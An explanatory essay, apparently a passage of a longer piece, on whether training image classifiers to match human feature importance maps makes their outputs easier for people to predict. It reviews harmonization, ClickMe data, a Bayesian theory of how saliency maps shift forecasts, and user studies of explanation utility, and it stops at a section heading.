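# Whether human-aligned feature importance makes vision models predictable to people

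## The claim and the concepts it rests on

An image classifier is a program, nowadays a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Classifiers are usually tested on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. For each picture, the network computes a score for every category and outputs the highest-scoring one. Its top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which that output matches the label. By the early 2020s the best networks rivalled people on this measure, but they did not always classify pictures the way a person would. In a well-known demonstration, a network that seemed to tell wolves from huskies was responding to whether the background was snow or grass. Someone who can see that the animal is a husky may therefore be unable to predict such a network's output.

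One proposed remedy is to make the network rely on the same parts of a picture that people do. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) developed a training method for this in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. In their introduction, they hoped that networks that recognize objects more as people do "would also resolve the problems with predictability and interpretability" of deep networks. No experiment in the paper supports this, and the four works cited for it are about methods for explaining networks, not human-like networks. The human data come from people who marked the important parts of pictures in online games, and from 199 people who sorted briefly shown pictures into animals and non-animals. Nobody predicted a network's answers. The hope may still be right, depending on what "human-like" and "predictable" mean.

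### Maps of what matters, from networks and from people

A feature importance map rates how much each part of an image matters to a decision. It is called a saliency map when researchers compute it from a network and show it as an explanation of the network's output. Fel and colleagues used the simplest kind, the gradient, which measures how much the network's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Displayed over the image as a heat map, it shows where the score is sensitive but not what it is sensitive to. For example, a bright patch on a fox's ear could mean that the network responds to the ear's shape or to the texture of the fur.

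A person has no score to differentiate, so human maps have to be collected by asking people. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) did this in *Learning what and where to attend* with an online game, ClickMe. The player sees an ImageNet picture with its category name above it and paints over the parts that are most informative for recognizing the object. A neural network receives only the painted parts, somewhat enlarged, and tries to name the category. The round ends when the right category is among the network's five best guesses or after seven seconds (47% of rounds ran out of time), and the player earns more points for finishing sooner. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 pictures. On animals they mostly painted over the faces, and on vehicles the front, the wheels and the cockpit.

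A player out for points might learn to paint what the network responds to instead of what a person would need. However, Linsley and colleagues report that ClickMe maps correlate strongly with maps from Clicktionary, an older game for two human players introduced in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017). They also tested whether the painted regions are enough for recognition by giving 120 people about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture contained an animal. People who saw the regions that ClickMe players favoured reached their best accuracy with 6% of the pixels visible, while those who saw the regions that draw the eye in free viewing needed the whole picture. The painted regions are therefore enough for recognition, but it is less clear whether they are the regions a player's own visual system used. Players knew the answer when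 they painted, so a ClickMe map is closer to a considered opinion about which parts of the picture identify the object.

To score a network against these opinions, Fel and colleagues took pictures from ImageNet's validation set, which networks do not train on, and averaged the human maps for each one. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between the human map and the network's saliency map. It is 1 if the pixels fall in the same order of importance in both maps and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. People do not agree perfectly with each other either. When the researchers split the players into random halves and correlated the two halves' maps, the average over 1,000 splits was 0.66. The alignment score divides by that figure:

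$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\text{mean correlation between network and people}}{0.66}$$

A score of 100% means that a network agrees with people as well as one half of the players agrees with the other half. The best of the 84 networks, DenseNet121, scored 38%, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.25. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, scored 22%, no better than a network with 63% accuracy. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. Only 42 of the 84 networks beat a control that used the average ClickMe map, which mostly favours the centre of the frame, for every picture.

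The downward trend covers networks from 2014 to 2022. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still scores its models with ClickMe maps and the same protocol.

### Harmonization

Harmonization trains a network to classify correctly and to match human feature importance maps at the same time. Training consists of adjusting the network's internal weights so as to shrink a number, the loss. The harmonization loss is a sum of three parts:

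$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| \, z\big(P_i(g(f,x))\big)^{+} - z\big(P_i(\phi)\big)^{+} \right\|_2 \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{CCE}(f,x,y) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

Here *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label, *f* is the network, and θ is the network's weights. The network's saliency map is *g(f, x)*, and the human map is φ. The middle term, cross-entropy, is the standard classification loss, which is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The last term penalizes large weights, a common way to avoid fitting the training pictures too closely. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the first and last terms count.

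The new part of the loss is the distance between the two maps. *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis (Fel, 2024), explains why this distance is more complicated than a plain subtraction. People paint with a mouse, in seconds, so their maps are not exact to the pixel. The function *P* therefore blurs and shrinks both maps to a series of *N* sizes, called a Gaussian pyramid, and the loss adds up the mismatch at every size. A saliency map that marks an ear a few pixels off matches poorly at the finest size but well at the coarser ones. Gradients and painting frequencies also come on different scales, so the function *z* rescales each map to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and only relative importance counts. The plus sign then sets all negative values to zero, which confines the comparison to regions that matter more than average to the person or to the network. Many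 ImageNet pictures have no ClickMe map, and for those the loss omits this distance.

Fel and colleagues harmonized four networks. The largest change was in a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts the picture into patches and computes how much each patch should draw on the others. Its alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, or from about 0.19 to 0.48 in raw correlation, and its top-1 accuracy improved by 4%. Two of the other networks improved similarly. The last, EfficientNetB0, gained a good deal in alignment but very little in accuracy. Harmonized networks also agreed better with the Clicktionary maps, which were not used in training.

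That result shows that human-like feature use need not reduce accuracy. It is weaker evidence about how the networks decide, because the score measures the same quantity the loss trains for, although on new pictures. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that two observers can pick out the same regions and still use them differently, and they tried to check for this with a speeded animal-recognition task.

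There is a mathematical argument that the difference should vanish as alignment becomes perfect. Fel proves that if two classifiers have identical saliency maps for every possible input, their outputs differ by at most a constant. For gradient maps, this is because if the gradients of *f* and ψ are equal everywhere, then *f* − ψ has zero gradient everywhere and cannot vary. If one of the classifiers were a person, they could predict a perfectly aligned network's output from their own judgement, up to that constant. But the theorem requires the maps to be equal at every point of the input space, including images unlike any real photograph, and a correlation of 0.48 on ordinary pictures falls far short of that. A ClickMe map is also not the gradient of a player's judgement.

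### What counts as predicting a classifier

Research on explanations has a more exact sense of "predictable". Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. A prediction task measures this, and they distinguish two forms, adapted from a 2017 proposal by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In forward simulation, the participant sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input. For example, in forward simulation a participant might see a photograph of a husky in the snow and predict how the network will label it. In counterfactual simulation, the participant might learn that the network labelled the husky a wolf, then predict its label when the snow is replaced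 with grass.

Hase and Bansal worked with film reviews and income records, not images, but their design addresses problems that any prediction task has. In the original proposal, participants see an explanation of the same case they have to forecast, and many explanations reveal the answer. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants instead studied explanations of some cases and then forecast the model's answers on others. They had already forecast those other cases once, after studying the examples without explanations, so any improvement had to come from the explanations. Forecasts clearly improved in only a few conditions. Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's answer. These ratings did not predict whose forecasts would be right, so people's sense that they understand a model is a poor substitute for testing whether they can predict it.

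ConvNeXt classifies 85.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly. A participant who knows nothing about the model, but always forecasts the correct category, will therefore predict its answer about 86% of the time and foresee none of its errors. Because of this, two kinds of forecast need separate names. Output prediction is forecasting which label the model will give, right or wrong. Failure prediction is forecasting whether the model will be wrong.

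Suppose the network is about to call the husky in the snow a wolf, and three people make a forecast:

- Ann says "wolf". She has predicted the output, and if she knows a husky when she sees one, the failure too.
- Ben says the network will get this one wrong but cannot say how. He has predicted the failure and not the output.
- Carla says "husky", because it is a husky. She is wrong on both counts here, though her habit will serve her well on most other pictures.

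If wolf and husky are the only possible labels, Ben's answer also determines the model's output, but with 1,000 categories it leaves 999 possible outputs. Hase and Bansal guarded against Carla's strategy by choosing test cases so that the model was right on half of them, which reduces her accuracy to 50%.

Carla's forecasts also complicate comparing a harmonized network with an ordinary one. If harmonization makes the network more accurate, her forecasts become more accurate by about the same amount, although she understands the network no better. A fair comparison has to use networks of equal accuracy or balance the pictures in the same way.

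### Two claims in one sentence

The hope in the 2022 introduction contains two claims that require different experiments. The explanation claim is that saliency maps help people predict a model. To test it, researchers show one group of participants the model's answers with the maps and another group the answers alone, then compare the two groups' predictions. This test works with any classifier, human-aligned or not. The alignment claim is that a human-aligned model is easier to predict even for someone who has never seen one of its saliency maps. Testing this claim requires at least two models that differ in how human-like their feature use is, but no explanations.

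Either claim could hold without the other. Saliency maps might be most useful when a model is least human-like. If a network relies on the snow in an image, for example, people can learn something unexpected from a map that highlights the snow. A model might also be easy to predict because it relies on the same features people do, in which case its maps would only confirm what people already assumed.

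In experiments with ordinary classifiers, saliency maps helped participants in two settings but not in a third. In his thesis, Fel offers two hypotheses for the failure, one of which is that the model's strategies may be so far from human reasoning that a map of them makes no sense to anyone. If so, alignment would help by making the *maps* useful. Fel also suggests that some classifiers may be easier to predict than others of equal accuracy, which is the alignment claim with accuracy held constant. To separate these possibilities, an experiment would need four groups of participants, for an aligned and an ordinary model, each with and without maps.

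### The promise since then, and who tested it

Before harmonization was introduced, Linsley and colleagues reported that training on ClickMe maps made a network's features "more interpretable". Their evidence was that the network's attention maps accounted for 88.56% of the explainable variation in human maps, compared with 64.21% without such training, and overlapped better with the outlines of objects in another set of photographs. These results measure alignment, and if interpretability means overlap with human maps, a human-aligned model is interpretable by definition and no experiment with participants could show otherwise.

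The thesis repeats the 2022 sentence almost word for word and extends its claim to 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change faster than their input. Fel found that the saliency maps of such a network matched ClickMe maps more closely than a harmonized ResNet50's did, even though the 1-Lipschitz network had no training on human maps. He wrote that closer alignment can "enhance the predictability, interpretability, and performance" of recognition models in industry. A neighbouring chapter describes a carefully built prediction task with 1,150 participants, but they predicted the behaviour of ordinary classifiers only. The alignment chapter reports no such test of a harmonized or 1-Lipschitz model.

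Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, aligned a vision transformer with human attention by retraining only its self-attention weights, about a third of the total. The training data came from SALICON, a dataset that uses mouse movements to approximate where people look when they view pictures freely. Knights trained a control network the same way but shuffled the human attention maps among the pictures. The tuned network matched the human maps better than the original and the control did on all five measures. Its attention also became more like people's in some ways, with more weight on people and animals and a more concentrated focus. The original network's attention was slightly denser on large objects than on small ones (a difference of 0.007). After tuning, it was slightly denser on small objects (0.009), as human attention is by a larger margin (0.030). Accuracy stayed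 the same. An equivalent procedure on a ResNet-50, an older type of network, made its alignment worse and cut its accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%.

Knights calls the result a "genuine improvement to model interpretability" on the grounds that the concepts psychologists use for human gaze now apply to the network's attention maps. No participant interpreted or predicted the network. The design also gives reason to expect little gain in predictability. Part of the training loss penalized any change in the network's final internal representation, and the layer that turns this representation into a label stayed frozen. To the extent that training achieved its aims, the tuned network gives much the same labels as before but has a different attention map. Without seeing the map, people would find those labels about as hard to predict as before.

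*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) did test people. Thomas Serre, the senior author of the harmonization work, is a co-author. The study covers six vision transformers, none of them trained on human maps. The researchers extracted features, or learned patterns that a network responds to, and showed participants pictures that strongly activated a given feature. Participants then either clicked where the feature would respond in a new picture or described it in words. The analysis covers 377 participants. Networks whose important regions overlapped more with people's did not have significantly more intelligible features. The correlation was 0.14 for locating a feature, and 0.21 and 0.30 for two measures of describing it. Features were more intelligible in networks that agreed with people about which broad kinds of thing resemble each other, for example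 that a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass. On one of two datasets, the correlations between this agreement and intelligibility were about 0.85.

Six networks is a small sample, and on the other dataset even a correlation of 0.71 was not significant, so a moderate benefit from using the same regions as people could easily have been missed. Participants also predicted where a feature would respond, not which label the network would give. Even so, the result counts against the 2022 claim about interpretability. Colin and colleagues suggest that a network can use the same regions as people and still encode what is there in features people cannot understand. If they are right, the 2022 claim about predictability is also in doubt.

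## A theory of how people predict an image classifier

A network that decides as people do should be easier to predict if people start from the label they would give themselves, but the resemblance may not help if they start from a general idea of how computers work. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes a mathematical theory of how people make these predictions and tests it on one network. In the theory, a person who knows nothing else about a model expects it to give the label they would give. When they see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each label, and shift their prediction towards the label whose map matches better.

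### Projection as a starting point

In belief projection, people assume that a model will decide as they would. Yang, Folke and Shafto took the idea from social psychology. People who know nothing about a stranger's preferences tend to assume those preferences resemble their own. People also treat computers as social agents, even crediting them with personalities.

The same research group had already looked for projection in forecasts about an image classifier. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) told 631 online participants that a robot had learned to classify pictures but sometimes made mistakes. For each of 150 pictures, participants chose which of two labels the robot would give. One label was always correct. The robot was a version of ResNet-50, and the researchers picked the images so that it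 was wrong on 100 of them. On those 100, the other label was the robot's actual answer. Participants never learned whether their forecasts were right.

When people choose between only two labels, predicting the model's output is the same task as predicting its failures. This is much easier than picking one label out of 1,000, and it also makes projection easy to recognize. Someone who knows every correct label and always predicts that the model will output it would score 100% on the pictures the model got right, 0% on those it got wrong and 33% overall. Someone who tosses a coin would score 50% on both. The 76 participants who saw no explanations scored 85.3% when the model was right and 32.5% when it was wrong. Their overall score of 49.8% is no better than chance, but they were not guessing at random, since they expected the correct label on about two-thirds of the pictures the model got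 wrong.

The results for category familiarity support the same conclusion. For each pair of labels, seven raters judged whether they could match pictures to the right names. Most people can tell a barn from a flagpole, but fewer can tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier. The more familiar the pair, the better participants predicted the model when it was right and the worse they predicted it when it was wrong. They seem to have assumed that the model would do well on the pairs they found easy themselves.

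These results fit projection, but they also fit a simpler belief that the model is usually right. Participants who think robots are accurate will choose the correct label whenever they know it, which will happen more often for familiar categories. This belief would be reasonable, since ResNet-50 is right on about three-quarters of ordinary ImageNet pictures and participants could not know that it had misclassified two-thirds of the pictures they saw. The difference matters for the alignment claim because a model's resemblance to people doesn't help someone who only expects it to be accurate. To separate the two beliefs, researchers would need pictures on which people's impressions differ from what they know to be correct, as in a visual illusion, or pictures that have no correct label.

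Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used pictures of the second kind. An evolutionary algorithm had produced 48 synthetic images that AlexNet, an influential early network, classified as familiar objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. In the first of eight experiments, 200 people saw each image with the network's label and a label taken at random from another image, and chose which one they thought the machine had given. Expecting the machine to be accurate doesn't help here, so participants had to go by what the image looked like to them. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can anticipate the network's labels. However, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reanalyzed the data and argued that people agreed with the network much less than reported, because Zhou and Firestone had summarized each person's responses instead of using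 the full distribution. Projection may therefore work on such images, but perhaps not very well.

### How a saliency map changes the forecast

Yang, Folke and Shafto describe the effect of a saliency map with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the picture, *c* is a label and *e* is the saliency map. The prior, *P(c | x)*, is the probability a person assigns to the model answering *c* before they see the map. Projection enters the theory through this term. The posterior, *P(c | e, x)*, is the same probability after they have seen the map. The likelihood, *p(e | c, x)*, is the probability that they would themselves have given *e* as the explanation for *c*. The denominator sums over all available labels *c′* so that the posteriors add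 up to 1.

The likelihood depends on how closely the saliency map matches the one people would draw:

$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\!\big[-\lambda\,\big(1 - \mathrm{sim}(e, e^{P}_{c})\big)\big]$$

Here $e^{P}_{c}$ is the map people would draw for the label *c*, and sim is a similarity between 0 and 1. The positive decay rate λ sets how fast the likelihood falls as the two maps diverge. When λ is close to 0, saliency maps hardly change people's forecasts, and when it is large, a small difference in similarity determines them. This rate is the only number in the theory that the researchers fitted to people's forecasts. The exponential curve comes from a law that the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987, under which people's tendency to treat two things alike falls roughly exponentially as the things become less similar.

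For the similarity itself, the researchers used cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(e, e^{P}_{c}) = \frac{\sum_i e_i \, e^{P}_{c,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \big(e^{P}_{c,i}\big)^2}}$$

The index *i* runs over the pixels, so $e_i$ is the importance of pixel *i* in the saliency map and $e^{P}_{c,i}$ is its importance in the drawn map. The numerator is large when the same pixels are important in both. The denominator cancels differences in overall brightness. If a saliency map highlights the left half of a picture evenly and a person would have marked only the top left quarter, the similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the two maps have no pixels in common, it is 0.

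The husky in the snow illustrates what the formulas imply. The only options are "husky" and "wolf", and all the values are invented. A person gives "husky" a prior of 0.73, and λ is 5. In the first case, the saliency map mostly highlights the snow. Its similarity is 0.3 to the map the person would draw for "husky", which covers the animal, and 0.7 to the one they would draw for "wolf", which includes much of the wintry background. In the second case, the saliency map highlights the animal's face, and the similarities are 0.70 and 0.65, respectively.

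| Case | Label | Prior | Similarity | exp[−5(1 − sim)] | Prior × exponential | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Husky | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.022 | 0.27 |
| Snow | Wolf | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.223 | 0.060 | 0.73 |
| Face | Husky | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.223 | 0.163 | 0.78 |
| Face | Wolf | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.174 | 0.047 | 0.22 |

The table leaves out the λ in front of the exponential because it is the same for both labels and cancels. The snow map changes the person's forecast from "husky" to "wolf". The face map makes them slightly more confident in "husky". If the network answered "wolf" both times, only the snow map helped.

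With two labels, the theory reduces to a simpler rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid e, x)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid e, x)} = \frac{P(\text{true} \mid x)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid x)} \times \exp\!\big[\lambda\,(s_{\text{true}} - s_{\text{wrong}})\big]$$

Here $s_{\text{true}}$ and $s_{\text{wrong}}$ are the similarities of the saliency map to the maps drawn for the correct and the wrong label. Only the difference between them affects the forecast. With a prior of 0.73 on the correct label and a λ of 5, $s_{\text{wrong}}$ has to exceed $s_{\text{true}}$ by about 0.2 before the person switches their forecast to the wrong label. If they start out 95% sure of the correct label, the difference has to be about 0.6.

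Under this rule, a saliency map that resembles neither drawing, with a similarity of 0.1 to both, does not change the forecast. In this theory, even a bizarre map is evidence of an error only if it looks more like a reason for the wrong label than for the right one.

### How the researchers tested the theory

The test used 89 pictures from 30 ImageNet categories. ResNet-50 had classified 30 of the pictures correctly and 59 incorrectly. About half of the errors were on natural adversarial images, which are unedited photographs that people find easy but networks confidently misclassify. As in 2021, participants chose between the correct label and one other. For the pictures ResNet-50 got right, the other label was the category it most often confused with the correct one.

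To make a saliency map, the researchers covered the picture with 1,000 random masks, each leaving different smooth patches visible. They recorded the probability the network gave to its label under each mask, then averaged the masks, giving more weight to those with a higher probability. The patches that best preserved the network's label are brightest in the map. Because this method measures the effect of hiding parts of a picture, its maps can differ from the gradient maps that Fel and colleagues used to score alignment.

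Different groups of people supplied the parts of the formula. A group of 41 participants made forecasts without saliency maps, and the share who chose a label for a picture became the prior for that label. Another 46 made forecasts with the maps. Two further groups drew on blurred versions of the pictures, 65 people for the correct labels and 72 for the wrong ones, and the researchers averaged their drawings. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analyses. They departed from the plan only once, by loosening the rule for excluding people whose drawings were far from the group's average, because the original rule would have removed 82% of those who drew for the correct labels. The conclusions were the same under both rules.

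Without saliency maps, 73% of forecasts were the correct label. The maps raised prediction accuracy by about 14 percentage points when the model was wrong and lowered it slightly when it was right. The results closely resemble those of 2021, where the full explanation consisted of saliency maps and four example pictures:

| Participants | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
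|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Vong and colleagues, no explanation | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
| Yang, Vong and colleagues, maps and examples | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |
| Yang, Folke and Shafto, no explanation | 86% | 33% | 51% |
| Yang, Folke and Shafto, maps | 83% | 47% | 59% |

When the model was wrong, the maps raised people's accuracy at predicting its answer from well below chance to just below it. These are averages, and the effect varied greatly between maps. For one picture, participants without a map leaned towards "toaster", while those who saw the map were confident, correctly, that the model had answered "quill". But 33 of the 89 maps made predictions worse.

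A saliency map could produce gains like these just by making people more suspicious of the model, whether or not it was wrong. One check is to compare how often participants expected the correct label when the model was right and when it was wrong. In the 2022 experiment, participants without maps expected the correct label 86% of the time when the model was right and 67% when it was wrong, a gap of 19 points. With maps, the figures were 83% and 53%, a gap of 30 points, so the maps did help people tell errors from correct answers. In 2021, the full explanation widened the gap only from about 18 points to 23, so more of its effect was general doubt.

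General doubt about a model's answers is useful when two-thirds of them are wrong, but less useful when most are right. If the 2021 effects stayed the same on other mixes of pictures, explanations would lower overall prediction accuracy for any model that is right more than about 64% of the time. For the 2022 maps, the threshold is about 82%, but this estimate is rough because the small loss on correct answers could be due to chance. ConvNeXt, at 85.8% accuracy, is above both thresholds. Someone whose job is to catch errors might still accept lower overall prediction accuracy to catch more of them. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, found no convincing evidence that saliency maps help people with simple image classification tasks.

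### How well the theory fits

The theory predicted well what people would choose after seeing a map. Across the 89 pictures, the prediction accuracy it implied had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the accuracy participants achieved. This was the only analysis the researchers had not registered in advance. The correlation is also less impressive than it looks, because the theory takes its prior from other people's forecasts for the same pictures. A picture that misleads people without a map will probably mislead many of those who see one, and this alone would produce a good correlation.

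A better test of the part about maps is whether it improves on the prior. For each picture, Yang, Folke and Shafto fitted λ to the other 88 and then predicted the forecasts for the one left out. They compared the full theory with three reduced versions:

- One used only the prior, as if the saliency map had no effect.
- Another replaced cosine similarity with the sum of the differences between the maps, pixel by pixel.
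- The last replaced the exponential with a curve that does not fall steadily as the maps become less similar.

The full theory's mean squared error was 0.014 lower than that of the prior alone, 0.005 lower than that of the version with a different similarity measure, and 0.015 lower than that of the version with the wrong curve. The reported changes in accuracy from map to map imply that the prior alone had an error of about 0.035, so comparing maps removed roughly 40% of it. Comparing maps with the wrong curve was no better than ignoring the map, while the choice of similarity measure mattered less.

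However, the researchers did not quite measure people's own explanations. Participants who drew for the correct label were told to enclose the object, while those who drew for the wrong label were told to enclose the regions they believed "the robot attended to" when it found that category in the picture. This second group had to theorize about the robot, and people may think that robots look at things they would ignore themselves. If so, part of the theory's success comes from people's ideas about machines and not from projection. Also, different people drew the maps and made the forecasts, so the data describe groups and cannot show that individuals compare a saliency map with the one they would draw.

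In an earlier experiment with the same 89 pictures, *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) assigned 160 people to see saliency maps, example pictures, both or neither. According to the paper's regression, a typical participant without explanations predicted the network's answer on 26% of the natural adversarial images. Saliency maps raised this to 49%, and examples to 35%. On ordinary photographs that the network got wrong, maps raised participants' accuracy from 27% to 44%, a significantly smaller improvement. Every kind of explanation lowered participants' accuracy when the network was right.

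Folke and colleagues suggest that saliency maps are more useful on adversarial images because the network relies on strange features there, and the maps show it. This is plausible, but in the later formula, strangeness has no effect unless the strange region is closer to what people would mark for the wrong label. A version in which unfamiliar maps make people doubt the model in general might fit better, and would also explain the general doubt in the 2021 results. The 2022 study could not test this because it treated all errors as one kind, after pilot work found no clear difference between adversarial and ordinary ones.

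In both the theory and these experiments, people see an explanation of the same answer they have to predict, a setup that Hase and Bansal avoided. In 2021 the researchers even used a simulated learner to select sets of four example pictures that would lead the learner to the network's answer. Success in such a task shows that people can infer the network's answer from an explanation, but not that they have learned to predict the network on new pictures.

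### What the theory implies for human-aligned models

Yang, Folke and Shafto tested an ordinary ResNet-50 and did not vary how human-like the model was. Applying their theory to a human-aligned model is therefore an inference that their study did not test.

Before people see any saliency maps, projection should succeed more often with a human-aligned model only if the model also agrees with people's answers more often. Someone who projects and knows every correct label, like Carla, will predict a network correctly exactly as often as the network is right, whether it relies on the animals or the snow. At equal accuracy, then, alignment can help only on pictures that people find difficult. If the aligned network makes the same mistakes as people, projection will predict some of its errors. If it errs mainly on pictures that leave people unsure, they can treat their own uncertainty as a warning.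 Matching people's feature importance maps does not by itself guarantee either pattern of errors.

Once people see the maps, the effect depends on whether the model is right. When a human-aligned model is right, its saliency map should look like the one people would draw for the correct label. The map then supports a forecast that was already correct, so people should lose less accuracy than they did with ResNet-50's stranger maps. When the model is wrong, the same resemblance can mislead people. The face map in the worked example came from a network that called a husky a wolf, and it left the person 78% sure of "husky". A person would point to the same face to justify either label, so a human-looking map gives little warning of the error, whereas the snow map from a less human-like network revealed it.

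This problem should be worst when the two labels belong to the same part of the picture, as with breeds of dog. When they belong to different parts, a human-like map could be a very good warning. In one trial of the 2021 study, ResNet-50 labelled a picture of a barn "flagpole". Its saliency map gave more weight to the weathervane than to the building, which hinted at the mistake. If a human-aligned model made this mistake by relying on whatever looks most like a pole, its map might have a similarity of 0.8 to people's drawing for "flagpole" and 0.2 to their drawing for "barn". With the same prior and λ as before, belief in "barn" would fall from 0.73 to 0.12.

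It is uncertain whether a harmonized network would produce such a map. ClickMe players marked pictures only for the correct category, so the human maps used in harmonization don't show what people would mark for a wrong label. The training could make a network's maps look human when its answer is right but leave them unpredictable when its answer is wrong. It could also teach the network to highlight the main object whatever its answer, so the barn would be bright even when the answer was "flagpole".

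Some evidence from text suggests that people are less critical of explanations that match their own. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), participants evaluated saliency maps that highlighted words instead of regions of a picture. They tended to favor maps that highlighted the words they would have chosen. The researchers call this explanation confirmation bias and report that they had it too when they checked the maps before the study. The participants were judging the quality of explanations, and Hase and Bansal found that such judgments are a poor guide to whose forecasts will be right. But if people approve of a saliency map because it looks like their own, they have little reason to doubt the model's answer.

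## Experiments that train people with saliency maps and test them without

Researchers can test whether saliency maps teach people anything lasting about a model by having them study maps for some pictures, then predict the model's output on new pictures without maps. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports such an experiment, with 1,150 people recruited online and three ordinary classifiers. Maps clearly helped people predict a classifier that relied on the background, helped somewhat with one that sorted leaves, and did not help with one that confused two species of fox.

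### How the experiment worked

Each participant tried to predict one classifier's choices between two categories. They studied five pictures, each with the model's answer, and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. They did this three times, for a total of 15 training pictures and 21 predictions. The five latest training pictures remained available during each test, so that forgetting them would not be mistaken for misunderstanding the model.

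Participants in the baseline group saw only the pictures and the model's answers during training. Six other groups also saw saliency maps, made with a different method for each group. A control group saw maps that marked the parts of the picture that stand out to the eye and did not depend on the model. If saliency maps help only because they make people pay more attention, the control maps should help too.

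Participants saw no maps during the tests. Colin and colleagues explain why with an extreme case, a map that encodes only the model's answer, perhaps by being bright on the left for "husky" and on the right for "wolf". Anyone who noticed this pattern could predict the model's answers perfectly while the map was visible, but would know nothing about how the model tells the animals apart. Removing the maps also means participants gain nothing from an explanation they merely find convincing.

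Hase and Bansal had also hidden explanations during their tests, but Colin and colleagues criticize their design for showing participants the correct labels during training, which weren't needed to learn the model's behaviour. Participants also predicted the same cases twice, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. In the new experiment, participants saw the model's answers but not the correct labels, and each person belonged to only one group. Comparing different people adds noise, and each group had only about 30 members after screening.

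The researchers excluded anyone who failed a practice session with cat pictures, failed a quiz on the instructions, or gave a wrong answer on a training picture repeated in one of the tests, which left 723 of the 1,150 recruits. The practice session required people to use saliency maps, so the results apply to people who can use a map when the task is easy.

### Why half the answers were wrong

For the husky and fox classifiers, the researchers chose pictures so that the model was wrong on half of them. As in Hase and Bansal's test, someone like Carla, who always names the right animal, would then score only 50%, so prior knowledge cannot be mistaken for understanding the model. The researchers did not balance the leaf pictures this way because they did not expect participants to know any botany.

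Prior knowledge causes a similar problem when language models replace the human participants. *ConSim* (2025) uses the same experimental structure but has a language model make the predictions, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that when the category names are visible, adding explanations to the prompt improves the language models' predictions only slightly. The paper suggests this is because the models rely mainly on what they already know about the classification task.

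### The Utility score

Colin and colleagues measure the benefit of an explanation by dividing the accuracy of people who trained with it by the accuracy of people who trained without it:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here *x* is a new picture and *f(x)* is the model's answer. $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who studied *K* pictures with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who studied the same pictures without them. The correct label does not appear in the formula, so predicting a model's error counts as much as predicting a correct answer. A score of 1 means the explanation made no difference.

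The paper defines the overall Utility score, which combines the three tests, as the area under the curve of Utility-*K*, but the published figures match a simple average. For the husky classifier, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the answers in the three tests, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for the baseline group. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, which average 1.34. For the fox classifier, the Grad-CAM group scored 54.4%, 52.5% and 54.1%, compared with 58.8%, 62.2% and 58.8% for the baseline group. Those ratios are 0.93, 0.84 and 0.92, which average 0.90.

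The score is a ratio, so its maximum depends on the baseline. The baseline group averaged 61.6% on the husky classifier, which means a perfect explanation would score 1.62. The group averaged 75.2% on the leaf classifier, which limits the score to 1.33. So scores for different classifiers are not directly comparable.

| Maps seen in training | Husky or wolf | Leaf families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
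| Control (unrelated to the model) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Four of the methods use the gradient of the model's score with respect to the pixels. The plain gradient method shows this gradient directly, gradient × input multiplies it by the pixel values, Integrated Gradients adds it up along a path from a blank image to the picture, and SmoothGrad averages it over many noisy copies of the picture. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how much the score changes. Grad-CAM combines the network's last layer of feature maps into a smooth but coarse heat map.

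### Snow, leaves and foxes

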